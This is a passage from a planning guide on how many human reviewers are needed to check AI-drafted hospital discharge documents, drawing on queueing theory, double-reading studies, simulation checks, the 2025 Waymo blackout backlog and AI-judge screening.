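A team can often reduce these waits more by changing who reviews what than by hiring more people. Suppose B and C each spend an hour checking alone instead of reviewing together. Each can do this while the other meets with A. The three specialists now finish a set every two hours instead of three, with the same hours of work per set. They lose the discussion between B and C, which may be the only way to find an error that neither would recognise alone.

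Smaller groups may also work faster. *How Digital and Physical Care Team Interaction Affect Processing Times* (Gurvich, Wang and colleagues, 2017) estimated that using the smallest and most stable care teams would cut hospital doctors' processing time by 29%, while removing interruptions would cut it by 13%. These figures come from a single case study, so they may not hold elsewhere.

Fixed meeting times make it easier to bring people together, but documents must wait for the next meeting. If a doctor and a pharmacist meet every 20 minutes, a referral waits ten minutes on average, and half of the referrals wait longer than the discharge team's ten-minute limit. Meeting every ten minutes would keep waits within the limit if they could clear the queue each time, but it would interrupt both people six times an hour.

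A floating reviewer can stand in for whoever is missing. If a fourth person could replace A, B or C, two joint reviews could run at once and the team would finish two sets every three hours, doubling its output. But it is hard to find someone qualified in all three roles, and a less experienced stand-in may miss what the specialist would have caught.

Training an existing colleague as the stand-in can raise output less than expected, because that person may be needed elsewhere at the same moment. In one of Gurvich and Van Mieghem's examples, based on hours alone, cross-training should have raised output by 40%, but the gain was only 27% when the trainee already did joint work with the same group. Training someone from outside the group gave the full 40%. If a team's assignments are nested, it is safest to train someone who has no joint reviews with the group, directly or through other colleagues.

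The last option is successive review, in which one person reviews the document and another reviews it later. Nobody has to wait for a partner to be free, so the ordinary queueing calculation works again for each role. But the document passes through two queues, and the two people no longer discuss it. The second person may also simply agree with the first.

### Keeping the second judgement independent

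Breast cancer screening provides unusually large studies of this last problem, because two people often read each mammogram. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared second readers in England who could see the first reader's decision with others who couldn't, across about 1.1 million women. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman for more tests after her first screening, the second reader agreed an estimated 74.7% of the time if they could see that decision and 69.8% if they couldn't. When the first reader saw no reason for a recall, seeing the decision made almost no difference.

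Cooper and colleagues didn't assign readers to the two conditions at random. First readers also recalled fewer women where second readers couldn't see the first reader's decision. The second reader's decision couldn't have influenced them because it didn't exist yet, so the screening centres probably differed in other ways. The study found no clear difference in the number of cancers detected. It is good evidence that people follow an earlier decision, but weaker evidence that this harms patients.

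A first reviewer's seniority seems to increase their influence on the second. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) found that second readers in Scotland agreed more often with first readers who were more experienced than themselves. The researchers couldn't tell which second readers had looked at the first opinion, and they found no significant link between agreement and cancer detection. Still, a review team that always gives the first check to its most senior person may get less from the second check.

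An independent second check can find errors that the first reviewer missed, but it takes a lot of work when errors are rare. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 mammograms. First readers found 616 cancers, and second readers who couldn't see their decisions found another 82, or 13% more. Each additional cancer took roughly 1,200 second readings to find, and the second readings led to 612 more recalls in total. A team whose AI system makes frequent mistakes would need far fewer second reviews to catch each additional error.

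The law sometimes requires two checks. Under the EU's AI Act, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, an organisation may not act on a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as facial recognition in a public place, until at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Since the checks must be separate, a planner should count two full reviews per match rather than assume that one joint meeting will satisfy the rule.

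Independent reviewers will also disagree more often, and someone must settle those cases. In Cooper and colleagues' data, readers disagreed on 3.57% of mammograms when the first decision was hidden from the second reader and 3.37% when it was visible, a difference of two cases per thousand. How well a particular pair of reviewers agrees can matter much more. De Vries and colleagues estimated that a pair with low agreement (0.4 on a scale where 1 is perfect) would send 36 more cases per thousand to a third reader than a pair at 0.8. A team that switches to successive review should hide the first decision until the second reviewer has recorded theirs, and count the time spent settling disagreements as part of its workload.

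## Combining the parts into a staffing number and a roster

The discharge team's load now has four parts:

| Work | Minutes per hour | Load |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | 360 | 6 |
| Switching | 60 | 1 |
| Cross-checks | 60 | 1 |
| Rework | 72 | 1.2 |
| Total | 552 | 9.2 |

The baseline's eight reviewers would fall behind by 1.2 reviewer-hours every hour. After an eight-hour shift, the backlog would be 9.6 reviewer-hours, or about 63 documents at the new average of 9.2 minutes each.

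The Erlang C formula, with 9.2 minutes per document, gives these waits for larger teams:

| Reviewers | Utilisation | Average wait | Documents that wait over 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.92 | 8.4 minutes | 31% |
| 11 | 0.84 | 2.4 minutes | 7% |
| 12 | 0.77 | 1.0 minute | 1.4% |
| 13 | 0.71 | 0.4 minutes | 0.3% |

The baseline predicted an average wait of about one minute, with fewer than one document an hour exceeding the ten-minute limit. With eleven reviewers, about four an hour would exceed it, so the team needs twelve. If reviewers spend 70% of their paid time on review, the team needs 12 / 0.7 = 17.1, rounded up to 18 people on the payroll, for each hour it covers.

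### Counting each minute once

The total of 9.2 is right only if the four parts don't overlap. In the simulation from *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?*, developers spend their hours in a fixed order: talking to each other, monitoring agents, reviewing designs, solving problems that agents pass on, and coding. Each activity can use only the time left by the earlier ones, so no hour is counted twice.

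A review team can get the same protection by giving every minute in its time study exactly one label and then comparing the total with the sum of the parts. If the discharge team's log showed 500 minutes of review per hour instead of 552, either the planner counted 52 minutes twice or the team didn't log them. The planner should find out which before hiring anyone.

### What the waiting formula still ignores

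Twelve is only a corrected approximation, because the formula still ignores that each patient's five documents arrive together.

*Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) studies this problem for remote support of driverless cars. In one proposed system, when it is unclear what lies ahead, a car sends out several simulated versions of the situation at once, and a different operator responds to each. The paper found that such batches have a "pronounced effect" on performance. With batches, planners must also choose whether to aim for someone to be free to start at least part of a batch, or for enough people to be free to start all of it.

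The two targets are far apart for the discharge team. Suppose a patient's five documents all arrive at once and any reviewer can start any of them. With twelve reviewers, the team could start at least one document immediately for about half of the patients, but all five for only 30%. The average document would wait 5.5 minutes, and about one in five would miss the ten-minute limit. The team would need 16 reviewers to bring the average wait below one minute.

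If documents arrived in fives, eight reviewers would have almost the same 5.6-minute wait under the baseline load. Twelve reviewers therefore make up for the added work whether documents arrive singly or together, but they don't guarantee that the ten-minute limit will be met.

Review times within a case are also linked, because a complicated patient makes all five documents slow to review. In *Infinite-server queues with batch arrivals and dependent service times*, Pang and Whitt (2012) show that when nobody has to wait, such links don't change the average number of busy people but do change how much that number varies. With unlimited reviewers, the discharge team would average 9.2 busy people regardless of these links or how documents arrived. The standard deviation would be about 3.0 if documents arrived separately, 5.3 if they arrived in fives with unrelated review times, and 6.8 if all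 five documents for a patient always took equally long. In *The impact of dependent service times on large-scale service systems* (2012), Pang and Whitt conclude that links between review times affect staffing mainly through this variation, which a planner can't see in the total hours.

### Building a simulation

A discrete-event simulation can include these effects. It is a computer program that plays through many working days by jumping from one event to the next. For the discharge team, it needs five things:

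1. Events: a patient's documents arrive, a reviewer starts or finishes one, a laboratory result comes back, or somebody goes on a break.
2. Queues: where each document waits, and which one a free reviewer takes next.
3. Dependency rules, taken from the dependency map: which documents must wait for others, how often reviewers make corrections, and what each correction reopens.
4. Reviewer rules: who may review what, when people may pause a document, how long they need to resume it, and which reviews need two people.
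5. Outputs: each document's wait, the time until all five are closed, and how busy each role is.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends tracking the age of the approval queue, approvals per hour and the time reviewers spend on each item. If the simulation produces the same measures, the hospital can compare them with its records.

The review times should come from the pilot, and the program should draw whole patients instead of single documents. If one patient's documents took 4, 5, 6, 6 and 15 minutes, those five times should stay together. Otherwise, the simulation will leave out the links between a patient's review times, as the formula does.

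Exact calculation soon becomes impractical for this kind of system. *Essays on Stochastic Models of Service Systems* (Campello de Souza, 2013) models people who each handle several cases, with pauses while they wait for outside information. By its formula, twelve people with up to three cases each could be in about a trillion combinations of states, even without counting the cases that nobody has started.

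Other people should be able to rerun the simulation. *On the reproducibility of discrete-event simulation studies in health research* (2025) has a reporting checklist that covers the order in which each queue is served, where items enter and leave, how the researchers processed the input data, the distributions, the run length and the software version.

### Checking the simulation against known answers

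A simulation with programming errors can still produce believable waiting times. *Applying Queueing Theory Results to Verify and Validate a Simulation*, a textbook chapter, recommends building the program in stages and testing each stage against a formula. One test assumes unlimited staff, so nothing waits. In the chapter's example of a small factory, the tasks add up to 18.8 minutes per part, and the simulation gave 18.9 minutes in this test.

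The discharge team's program could go through these tests in order:

1. With eight reviewers, a load of 6 and separate arrivals, the average wait should be about 1.1 minutes.
2. If the documents arrive in fives, it should rise to about 5.6 minutes.
3. With the full load of 9.2 and unlimited reviewers, 9.2 should be busy on average.
4. With twelve reviewers and separate arrivals, the average wait should be about 1.0 minute.

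The first, second and fourth tests need review times that follow the same exponential distribution as the formula. The planner should wait until the program passes before switching to the pilot's times and turning on the dependency rules one at a time.

Simulation results won't match the formula exactly, because each run uses different random arrivals. *Mathematical proof of correctness*, a programming tutorial, simulates three doctors who each take ten minutes per patient, with a patient arriving every five minutes on average. The formula gives an average wait of 4.4 minutes. Two versions of the program gave 4.2 and 4.3 minutes, each from 20 runs of 4,000 minutes after a warm-up of 2,000. The tutorial accepts differences of up to 15%. Longer runs allow a stricter test. In *Capacity Control in a Single-Server Diagnostic–Treatment Queue with Heterogeneous Treatment Modes* (2026), 20 runs of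 50,000 time units each came within 0.22% of the calculated values.

A warm-up lets the queue settle before measurement starts. If the discharge team starts each morning with leftover documents, the simulation should begin with that backlog instead.

Passing these tests shows that the program follows its rules, but the rules may be wrong for the hospital. The planner should also simulate a past week with the staff who were on duty and compare the results with that week's log. Reviewers should see the rules too, since they will know if, for example, nobody takes the oldest document first.

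*What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* also reports its results well, listing the cheapest team in each scenario along with every team whose simulated results aren't reliably different. If simulated waits for twelve and thirteen reviewers overlap, the hospital should run the simulation longer before deciding that the thirteenth makes no difference.

### One reviewer per document or one per patient

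So far, any free reviewer takes the next document. The hospital could instead give all five of a patient's documents to one person. If she then needs only one minute of switching per patient, the switching load falls from 1 to 0.2 and the total falls from 9.2 to 8.4. But the work now comes in 42-minute pieces:

| | One reviewer per document | One reviewer per patient |
|---|---|---|
| Load | 9.2 | 8.4 |
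| Average time per piece of work | 9.2 minutes | 42 minutes |
| Average wait with 11 reviewers | 2.4 minutes | 5.0 minutes |
| Average wait with 12 reviewers | 1.0 minute | 2.1 minutes |

By these figures, giving each patient to one reviewer takes less work but makes patients wait longer, because each reviewer is busy for longer before they can take the next patient.

The comparison is unfair to whole-patient review, though. Patients do arrive separately, so the formula suits it fairly well, but documents arrive in fives, which raised the wait for one-by-one review to 5.5 minutes. The 2.1-minute wait for whole-patient review may even be too high, because adding up five documents' review times evens out some of the variation between them. If the five times were unrelated, an approximation in *Applying Queueing Theory Results to Verify and Validate a Simulation* gives a wait of about 1.3 minutes.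 If complicated patients make all five documents slow to review, the wait would stay closer to 2.1 minutes.

A short wait for the first document doesn't mean the patient leaves sooner. One reviewer needs 42 minutes for a typical case. Five reviewers who started together would finish the last document after about 21 minutes on average, or somewhat later if they had to approve some documents in order. The hospital might therefore usually give all of a patient's documents to one reviewer, and split them among several only when the patient is about to leave.

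A reviewer who handles whole cases will sometimes have to wait for a laboratory result, and can start another patient in the meantime. Campello de Souza describes the same pattern among social workers and emergency physicians. Organisations often limit how many cases each person may hold. With a higher limit, new cases get a reviewer sooner but may then wait longer for her attention. Research also tends to find that service gets worse as caseloads rise, according to the Tuck School of Business's *How to Reduce Wait Times Without Sacrificing Service*.

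A common way to set the limit is to divide each person's available hours by the hours a case needs. Campello de Souza criticises this method because it ignores how unpredictable the work is. The discharge team could start with a limit of two patients per reviewer and use the simulation to test other limits. The team should add switching time for every paused case, because the load of 8.4 is based on the assumption that reviewers usually finish a patient's case in one sitting.

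### Losing the second pair of eyes

When five people review a patient's five documents, several of them see the same dose. If one person reviews everything, she may misread the dose once and then accept it in all five documents.

The number of errors this would let through is hard to estimate. The closest evidence comes from hospitals that have two people check medicines. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* describes an older study that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double-checking and 2.98 with single checks. That is about one fewer error per 1,160 medicines, and the study's researchers questioned whether the difference mattered clinically. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* cites a systematic review that found too little evidence to say whether double-checking lowers error rates.

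Many studies don't establish whether the second check was independent. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* reports that a 2020 review found only two studies that described their checks as independent. People may also skip most of the check. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a hospital simulation exercise, participants completed a median of one of seven double-check items.

A checklist may recover some of what the team loses. In *Development and validation of a checklist*, eight physicists looked for errors that researchers had planted in automatically generated radiotherapy plans. They found 27 of 40 without a checklist and 35 of 40 with one. All eight worked without the checklist first, so practice may explain part of the gain. Among fourteen trainees split into groups with and without the checklist, the difference was smaller and not statistically significant.

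The discharge team could also keep a second reader for the medication list, the document that matters most. If a colleague spent three minutes per patient checking the list against the record, without seeing the first reviewer's decision, the load would rise by 0.6, to 9.0. That is still slightly less than the 9.2 for separate documents, and the second check would be planned rather than accidental.

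### How much the answer depends on the inputs

The correction rate and the cross-check time are two of the least certain inputs. This table varies both for the arrangement with one reviewer per document. Each cell gives the load, followed by the number of reviewers needed to keep fewer than one document an hour over the ten-minute limit:

| Cross-checks per patient | 5% corrected | 10% corrected | 20% corrected |
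|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 8.2: 11 reviewers | 8.8: 12 reviewers | 10.0: 13 reviewers |
| 5 minutes | 8.6: 12 reviewers | 9.2: 12 reviewers | 10.4: 14 reviewers |
| 10 minutes | 9.6: 13 reviewers | 10.2: 14 reviewers | 11.4: 15 reviewers |

If cross-checks take five minutes, halving the correction rate wouldn't reduce the number of reviewers needed, but doubling it would add two. Underestimating the correction rate is therefore riskier for the hospital than overestimating it.

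The table also assumes that re-reviews find no new errors. If they led to corrections as often as first reviews do, the load with 20% corrected and five minutes of cross-checks would be 14 instead of 10.4, and even fourteen reviewers couldn't keep up. The planner should find out how often re-reviews lead to corrections before refining the estimate for cross-checks.

The number of patients is uncertain too. *Staffing Large Service Systems Under Arrival-rate Uncertainty* (Zan, Hasenbein and Morton, 2013) addresses the case where planners must choose a staffing level knowing only how likely each arrival rate is. Suppose ten patients an hour leave on half of the days and fourteen on the other half. With twelve reviewers, the average wait is about 14 seconds on quiet days and 4.5 minutes on busy ones. The average over all documents is 2.7 minutes, compared with 1.0 if twelve patients an hour left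 every day.

### From twelve reviewers to a roster

Eighteen people who are each available 70% of the time provide 12.6 reviewers on average. If their availability were independent, fewer than twelve would be available about 28% of the time. Nine or fewer would be available about 6% of the time, and the backlog would grow during those periods. The roster should therefore stagger breaks and training.

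*Standardizing Patient Loads for Case Managers*, an article for hospital managers, advises having enough floating staff to cover the largest number of people who may be out on one day. If the 70% includes holidays and sick leave, the eighteen already include these floating staff, so the hospital shouldn't add them again.

Staffing also has to follow demand through the day. If only six patients an hour leave in the late afternoon, the load halves to 4.6, but the team still needs seven reviewers, because smaller teams need proportionally more spare time.

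Planners usually calculate each hour separately, which ignores any backlog from the hour before. If eight reviewers left 63 documents at the end of a shift, the twelve who replaced them would need almost three and a half hours to catch up. Campello de Souza notes that hour-by-hour planning becomes less reliable as pieces of work get longer, so it is especially risky for a team that gives each patient to one reviewer. One correction is to shift the demand curve later by the average length of a piece of work. If most patients' documents arrive around eleven, the team would plan for its busiest period at about 11:40.

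The roster also needs a rule for what happens to an unfinished case at the end of a shift. In Campello de Souza's 27 test cases, the calculated minimum staffing was 11% to 12% lower on average when people stayed to finish their current work than when they left on time. Part of that reduction comes from unscheduled overtime. If a reviewer hands over a case instead, the next person has to learn it first, so the discharge team should avoid giving anyone a new 42-minute case in the last half hour of a shift.

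## Preparing for many requests with one cause

Twelve reviewers can handle the discharge team's average load, with some room for a busy hour. A surge is harder to handle because a single event sends many items to review at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco caused such a surge for Waymo, a driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet.

### The San Francisco blackout

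A substation fire cut power to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to cross, then wait for an answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog.

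Waymo (2026) gives a timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Some signals had failed by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above their usual level and answers slowed. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and sped up its efforts to park the cars or return them to the depot.

SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes how this affected the city. A stationary Waymo blocked an ambulance that had set out at 5:14 p.m. City staff called the company's hotline for first responders at 5:28 and 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline, one of which lasted 53 minutes. They spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold. In Axios' *Power outage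 shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the mayor says he called Waymo's chief executive himself to get the cars off the road.

The city received the most reports about driverless cars between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service. Cars already on the road still had to reach a destination, and The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo chose not to cancel trips in progress so that riders would arrive safely.

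Accounts differ on how many cars stalled. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, says over 1,500 did. But Waymo's filing lists 1,593 stops of two minutes or more among 829 cars that operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The larger figure therefore counts stops, including repeat stops by the same car and stops for other reasons, such as congestion. Waymo at first declined to give the number, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

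In more than 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. SFCTA counted at least 63 times when people had to retrieve a car by hand.

The backlog probably didn't cause every problem that day. Firefighters found a Waymo in their way at the burning substation at about 2:20 p.m., more than two hours before Waymo's timeline shows requests surging.

### Shared causes and blocked cars

On a normal day, a request from one car doesn't make a request from another car across town more likely. During the blackout, every car that reached a dark signal might need the same confirmation. Suppose each of the 7,000 crossings had taken an agent one minute (an invented figure). Spread evenly from noon to 11 p.m., the crossings would have kept about 11 agents busy. If they had all come within one hour, they would have needed 117.

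Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars started having trouble.

The cars may also have delayed each other. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noticed that some robotaxis in pictures of the jams were blocking others. He suggests that clearing the jams might have required freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if the company treats each car as independent.

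Suppose three cars are stuck in a row and each request takes a minute to answer. If an agent starts with the front car, all three can leave within about three minutes. If she starts at the back, the first two cars she helps still can't move, and both answers may be out of date by the time the front car leaves. She might then have to answer those two requests again, giving five answers instead of three.

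Smith also suspects that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can cause longer delays than a shortage of staff alone. He says he has seen this problem in the wider industry, but he labels his explanation of the San Francisco jams as speculation. He wrote most of that explanation before Waymo described the backlog.

The evidence that the cars stopped in groups is stronger. About a quarter of the 42 incidents in SFMTA's records involved more than one driverless car. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, describes six Waymos blocking one intersection and seven blocking a road elsewhere. This makes Smith's explanation plausible, but it doesn't show that staff answered requests in the wrong order.

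### Why 70 agents for 3,000 cars tells us little

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that, as of 17 February 2026, about 70 remote agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is one agent for every 43 vehicles, but the ratio doesn't show how busy the agents were.

The load depends on how often cars need help and how long each request takes. If all 3,000 cars were on the road and each needed one minute of help every four hours, the load would be 12.5 and most agents would be idle. At one minute every hour, the load would be 50 and utilisation would be 0.71. At one minute every 20 minutes, the load would be 150, and 70 agents couldn't keep up.

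Nobody outside the companies can tell which of these is closest to the truth. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies, including Waymo and Tesla, how often remote staff help their vehicles. All seven refused to say, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Markey has since asked the federal road-safety regulator to investigate, as Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reports.

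To judge whether Waymo could handle another blackout, the city would need to know how many agents the company can add and how quickly, not just the usual request rate. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that at a hearing in March 2026, a Waymo manager said the company could increase the supply of agents as demand rose. Another couldn't say how many extra staff it had hired for surges.

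### What changed afterwards

Most of the changes Waymo describes in its filing reduce the number of requests or give earlier warning of them. The company can now mark a region as blacked out, so its cars have more context and need fewer confirmations. Staff also get an alert when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. SFCTA adds that Waymo has given hotline staff more training and created a system for deciding which problems to handle first.

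California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) also announces tighter rules. Companies must answer calls from first responders, such as firefighters and police, within 30 seconds, and must direct their cars to leave an emergency area within two minutes of an official's electronic order. The 30-second limit is for first responders' calls, which are a separate queue from the cars' own requests.

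Later incidents had different causes. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that holiday gridlock in San Francisco in July 2026 drained the batteries of idling Waymos, which then blocked traffic for hours. Remote agents can't recharge a battery, so more agents wouldn't have freed these cars.

Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that Waymo paused its service again on 18 November 2026, when cars got stuck on flooded streets in San Francisco. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026), an entry in an online incident registry, reports that this time the company said it had followed the storm in advance and reduced its fleet before the pause. At least two cars still got into trouble. Having fewer cars on the road probably limited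 the problem, but no comparison shows by how much.

### A surge for the discharge team

Suppose the hospital's record system fails for an hour. The AI system can't draft anything, so the reviewers soon run out of work. When the records come back, the AI system drafts the 60 missing documents over the next half hour, along with the usual 30. The load triples from 9.2 to 27.6 for 30 minutes. With twelve reviewers:

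- work that arrives: 27.6 × 30 = 828 reviewer-minutes
- work that the team finishes: 12 × 30 = 360 reviewer-minutes
- backlog: 828 − 360 = 468 reviewer-minutes

After the surge, the team has only 12 − 9.2 = 2.8 reviewers to spare for the backlog, so clearing it takes 468 / 2.8 ≈ 167 minutes. The average load over the hour and a half, including the outage, was still 9.2, so a daily summary might show nothing unusual.

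A document that arrives at the end of the surge waits 468 / 12 = 39 minutes. About 190 documents miss the ten-minute limit, and roughly two thirds of them arrive after the surge has ended. These figures are based on a steady flow of work, without random variation.

The result depends heavily on how many reviewers are at work:

| Reviewers | Backlog after 30 minutes | Longest wait | Time to clear the backlog |
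|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 528 reviewer-minutes | 53 minutes | 11 hours |
| 12 | 468 reviewer-minutes | 39 minutes | 2 hours 47 minutes |
| 14 | 408 reviewer-minutes | 29 minutes | 1 hour 25 minutes |
| 21 | 198 reviewer-minutes | 9 minutes | 17 minutes |

With ten reviewers, the backlog is only 13% larger than with twelve, but it takes four times as long to clear because the team has so little spare capacity. A team that looks efficient on ordinary days may need more than a full shift to recover from a half-hour incident.

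The spare reviewers from the waiting formula cover random variation, which rarely produces anything this large. On average, six patients leave every half hour. If patients left at random, 18 or more would leave in the same half hour about once in three years of daily eight-hour shifts. A record system could easily fail more often than that.

Daw and colleagues base staffing for remote vehicle support on the probability that requests exceed capacity. They warn that approximations based on the normal distribution (the bell curve) may be unreliable for rare extremes when requests are infrequent. The discharge team should therefore plan for surges separately, in six steps:

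1. List the events that could send many items to review at once.
2. Estimate how much work each event would bring and how long it would last.
3. Decide how long each type of item can safely wait.
4. Arrange reserves who can start in time.
5. Decide which items reviewers will take first.
6. Define what happens to an item while it waits.

### Causes, size and warning time

The planner can go through the common inputs on the dependency map and ask what would happen if each one failed or changed. For the discharge team, with invented figures, the answers might be:

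| Event | Extra work | How it arrives |
|---|---|---|
| The record system fails for an hour | 60 delayed documents, or 552 reviewer-minutes | Over half an hour |
| A model update doubles the correction rate | 72 reviewer-minutes per hour | Until somebody fixes it |
| The AI system misreads a unit from 8 a.m. and someone notices at noon | 80 documents to re-read, or 480 reviewer-minutes | All at once |

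The model update adds the least work per hour, but the extra work could last for days. The team would need 14 reviewers that whole time, so people who come in for an hour wouldn't be enough.

The size of the third surge depends on how soon somebody notices the error. If a reviewer reported it at 9 a.m., the team would have 20 documents to re-read instead of 80. An alert that goes off when several reviewers make the same correction within a short time could therefore save more work than an extra reviewer would.

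Some surges also come with a warning. In San Francisco, signals were dark about five hours before requests surged. The discharge team would have an hour's warning while the record system was down. The team should call its reserves when the system fails, because documents are already late by the time the queue grows.

### Finding reserves in time

To keep every wait within ten minutes during the surge, the hospital would need 21 reviewers from the first minute, nine more than usual. These nine reserves would have to stay for about 47 minutes. If the reserves arrived ten minutes after the surge began, the hospital would need twelve of them instead of nine. If they arrived more than about 18 minutes after it began, some documents would already have waited longer than ten minutes.

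Keeping nine spare people idle would be expensive, so reserves usually have to be people whose other work can pause for an hour. They need access to the system, authority to approve documents and recent practice, because an unprepared helper can do harm quickly. Markey's report describes a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. The mistake shows that a quick answer can be worse than a late one, although nobody has linked it to a surge in requests.

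The event that causes the surge may also affect the reserves. Waymo started returning cars to its depot at about 3 p.m. because its own facilities had lost power. Smith points out that if wireless communications had also failed, remote staff couldn't have helped the cars. If the discharge team's reserves use the same record system, they can't start early on the delayed documents, but they can log in and be ready when the system comes back.

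Urgent calls need a dedicated person. Waymo told the city that the surge in requests had also slowed its hotline responses, so people trying to report a blocked ambulance had to wait. The discharge team could keep one experienced reviewer out of the queue to take calls from the wards and decide who works on what.

### Deciding what to review first

The hospital may need fewer reserves if some documents can wait. The patient needs the medication list, the letter and the follow-up plan before going home, but the summary and the referral go to other doctors and could follow later. If all documents take about the same time to review, the three urgent ones create a load of 16.6 during the surge. With twelve reviewers taking these first, the longest wait for an urgent document would be about 11 minutes, and a thirteenth reviewer would reduce it to about eight. In this example, adding one reviewer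 and putting urgent documents first protects those documents as well as adding nine reviewers without changing the order.

However, with twelve reviewers, summaries and referrals would wait up to about 70 minutes. The team should also limit how long these wait, so that they don't stay at the bottom of the queue all day.

Among urgent items, reviewers should start with the ones that unblock the most other work per minute of review. Suppose a reviewer has two six-minute reviews. One, a question about a medicine, is holding up four patients, and the other is holding up one. If she starts with the first, the five patients wait a total of 4 × 6 + 12 = 36 minutes. In the opposite order, the total is 6 + 4 × 12 = 54 minutes.

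When many items share a cause, somebody should answer the question they have in common before everyone starts reviewing. If twelve reviewers each spend five minutes working out how the AI system misread a unit, they spend an hour in total. One person could do it in five minutes and send the answer to the rest.

Some work should also come first because delaying it could harm someone. A patient who went home this morning with a wrong dose may already be taking it. That patient's medication list should be corrected before the lists of patients who are on the ward, even though correcting it doesn't free a bed or release another document.

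### A safe state while waiting

Sometimes the reserves are late or the estimate was too low, so the team also needs a safe state, where an item can wait without causing harm. Several vehicle companies told Markey's office that their cars are often designed to reach what the industry calls a minimal risk condition, usually by pulling over to the side of the road, if they can't communicate with remote staff in time. Smith has long argued for a minimum standard for this condition, and he thinks the Waymos that stopped in intersections and traffic lanes show why one is needed.

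The safe state for a discharge document is that nobody outside the team can use it until a reviewer has approved it. A document should never count as approved just because it has waited too long. But patients can be harmed if they have to leave without the document, so the hospital needs a manual alternative, such as having a pharmacist write a short list of the patient's medicines directly from the record.

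The plan should also name who can stop new work from arriving, and when. In San Francisco, almost an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension of the service. The discharge team could hold back the AI system's delayed summaries and referrals until the urgent documents are done.

SFMTA wants regulators to require vehicle companies to write emergency plans that match the size of their fleets, test them in exercises with city agencies and update them as the fleets grow. A hospital could test its own plan by calling the reserves on an ordinary afternoon and measuring the time until the ninth person has opened a document.

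## Choosing between more reviewers, fewer reviews and slower AI output

Reserves can cover a surge, but not a daily shortage of reviewers. If the hospital could find only ten of the twelve reviewers the discharge team needs, documents would wait 8.4 minutes on average, and 31% would miss the ten-minute limit.

*SARC* lists four responses for when people can't respond to a case before the action becomes irreversible: add operators, send them fewer cases, block that type of action, or refuse any case that nobody answers in time. The hospital could also have a second AI system check the drafts, or change what people check.

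### Hiring more reviewers

Hiring is the only option that keeps the existing check on every document. Having twelve reviewers on duty instead of ten during each hour the team covers would require 18 people on the payroll instead of 15.

Hiring also fails when AI output keeps growing. *Flow-by-Flow* calculates that if review work grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays the overload by only 2.6 years. Such growth is a concern for institutions that accept work from anyone. In December 2025, the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the rise to AI drafting.

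The discharge team is better off because twelve patients leave every hour however fast the AI system writes. *Flow-by-Flow* excludes a similar case, AI-assisted diagnosis by a fixed medical staff, because the institution controls the caseload and hiring may keep pace. The hospital would lose this advantage if it kept asking the AI system for more documents per patient.

Before hiring, the hospital should also find out what a better AI system would cost. In the simulations in *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?*, the AI agents' capability mattered more than their price because more capable agents needed less supervision and let fewer bugs through.

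### Screening drafts with an AI judge

In Lin and Zhang's model from March 2026, a language-model judge screens outputs before they reach people. If the judge rejects a correct output, an AI worker has to redo good work. If it accepts a wrong one, a person still has to read and reject it, so the judge saves no human time.

In one of their numerical cases, five AI workers each produce 20 outputs an hour (taking the model's time unit as an hour). Three judges can each check 30 outputs an hour, and each person can review 10. The workers get 30% of their outputs wrong. The judges reject 10% of the correct outputs and accept 20% of the wrong ones, so out of every 100 outputs they pass 63 correct and 6 wrong. If people read only the outputs that pass, 91% of what they read is correct, compared with 70% without the judges.

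Lin and Zhang show that the best amount of screening falls into four regimes, depending on what is scarce. Their formulas give these results for the case, with one row for each regime:

| Reviewers | Tasks finished per hour without screening | With as much screening as possible | With the best amount | Best share to screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35 | 46 | 46 | 100% |
| 7 | 49 | 62 | 62 | 92% |
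| 8 | 56 | 64 | 65 | 65% |
| 10 | 70 | 64 | 70 | 0% |

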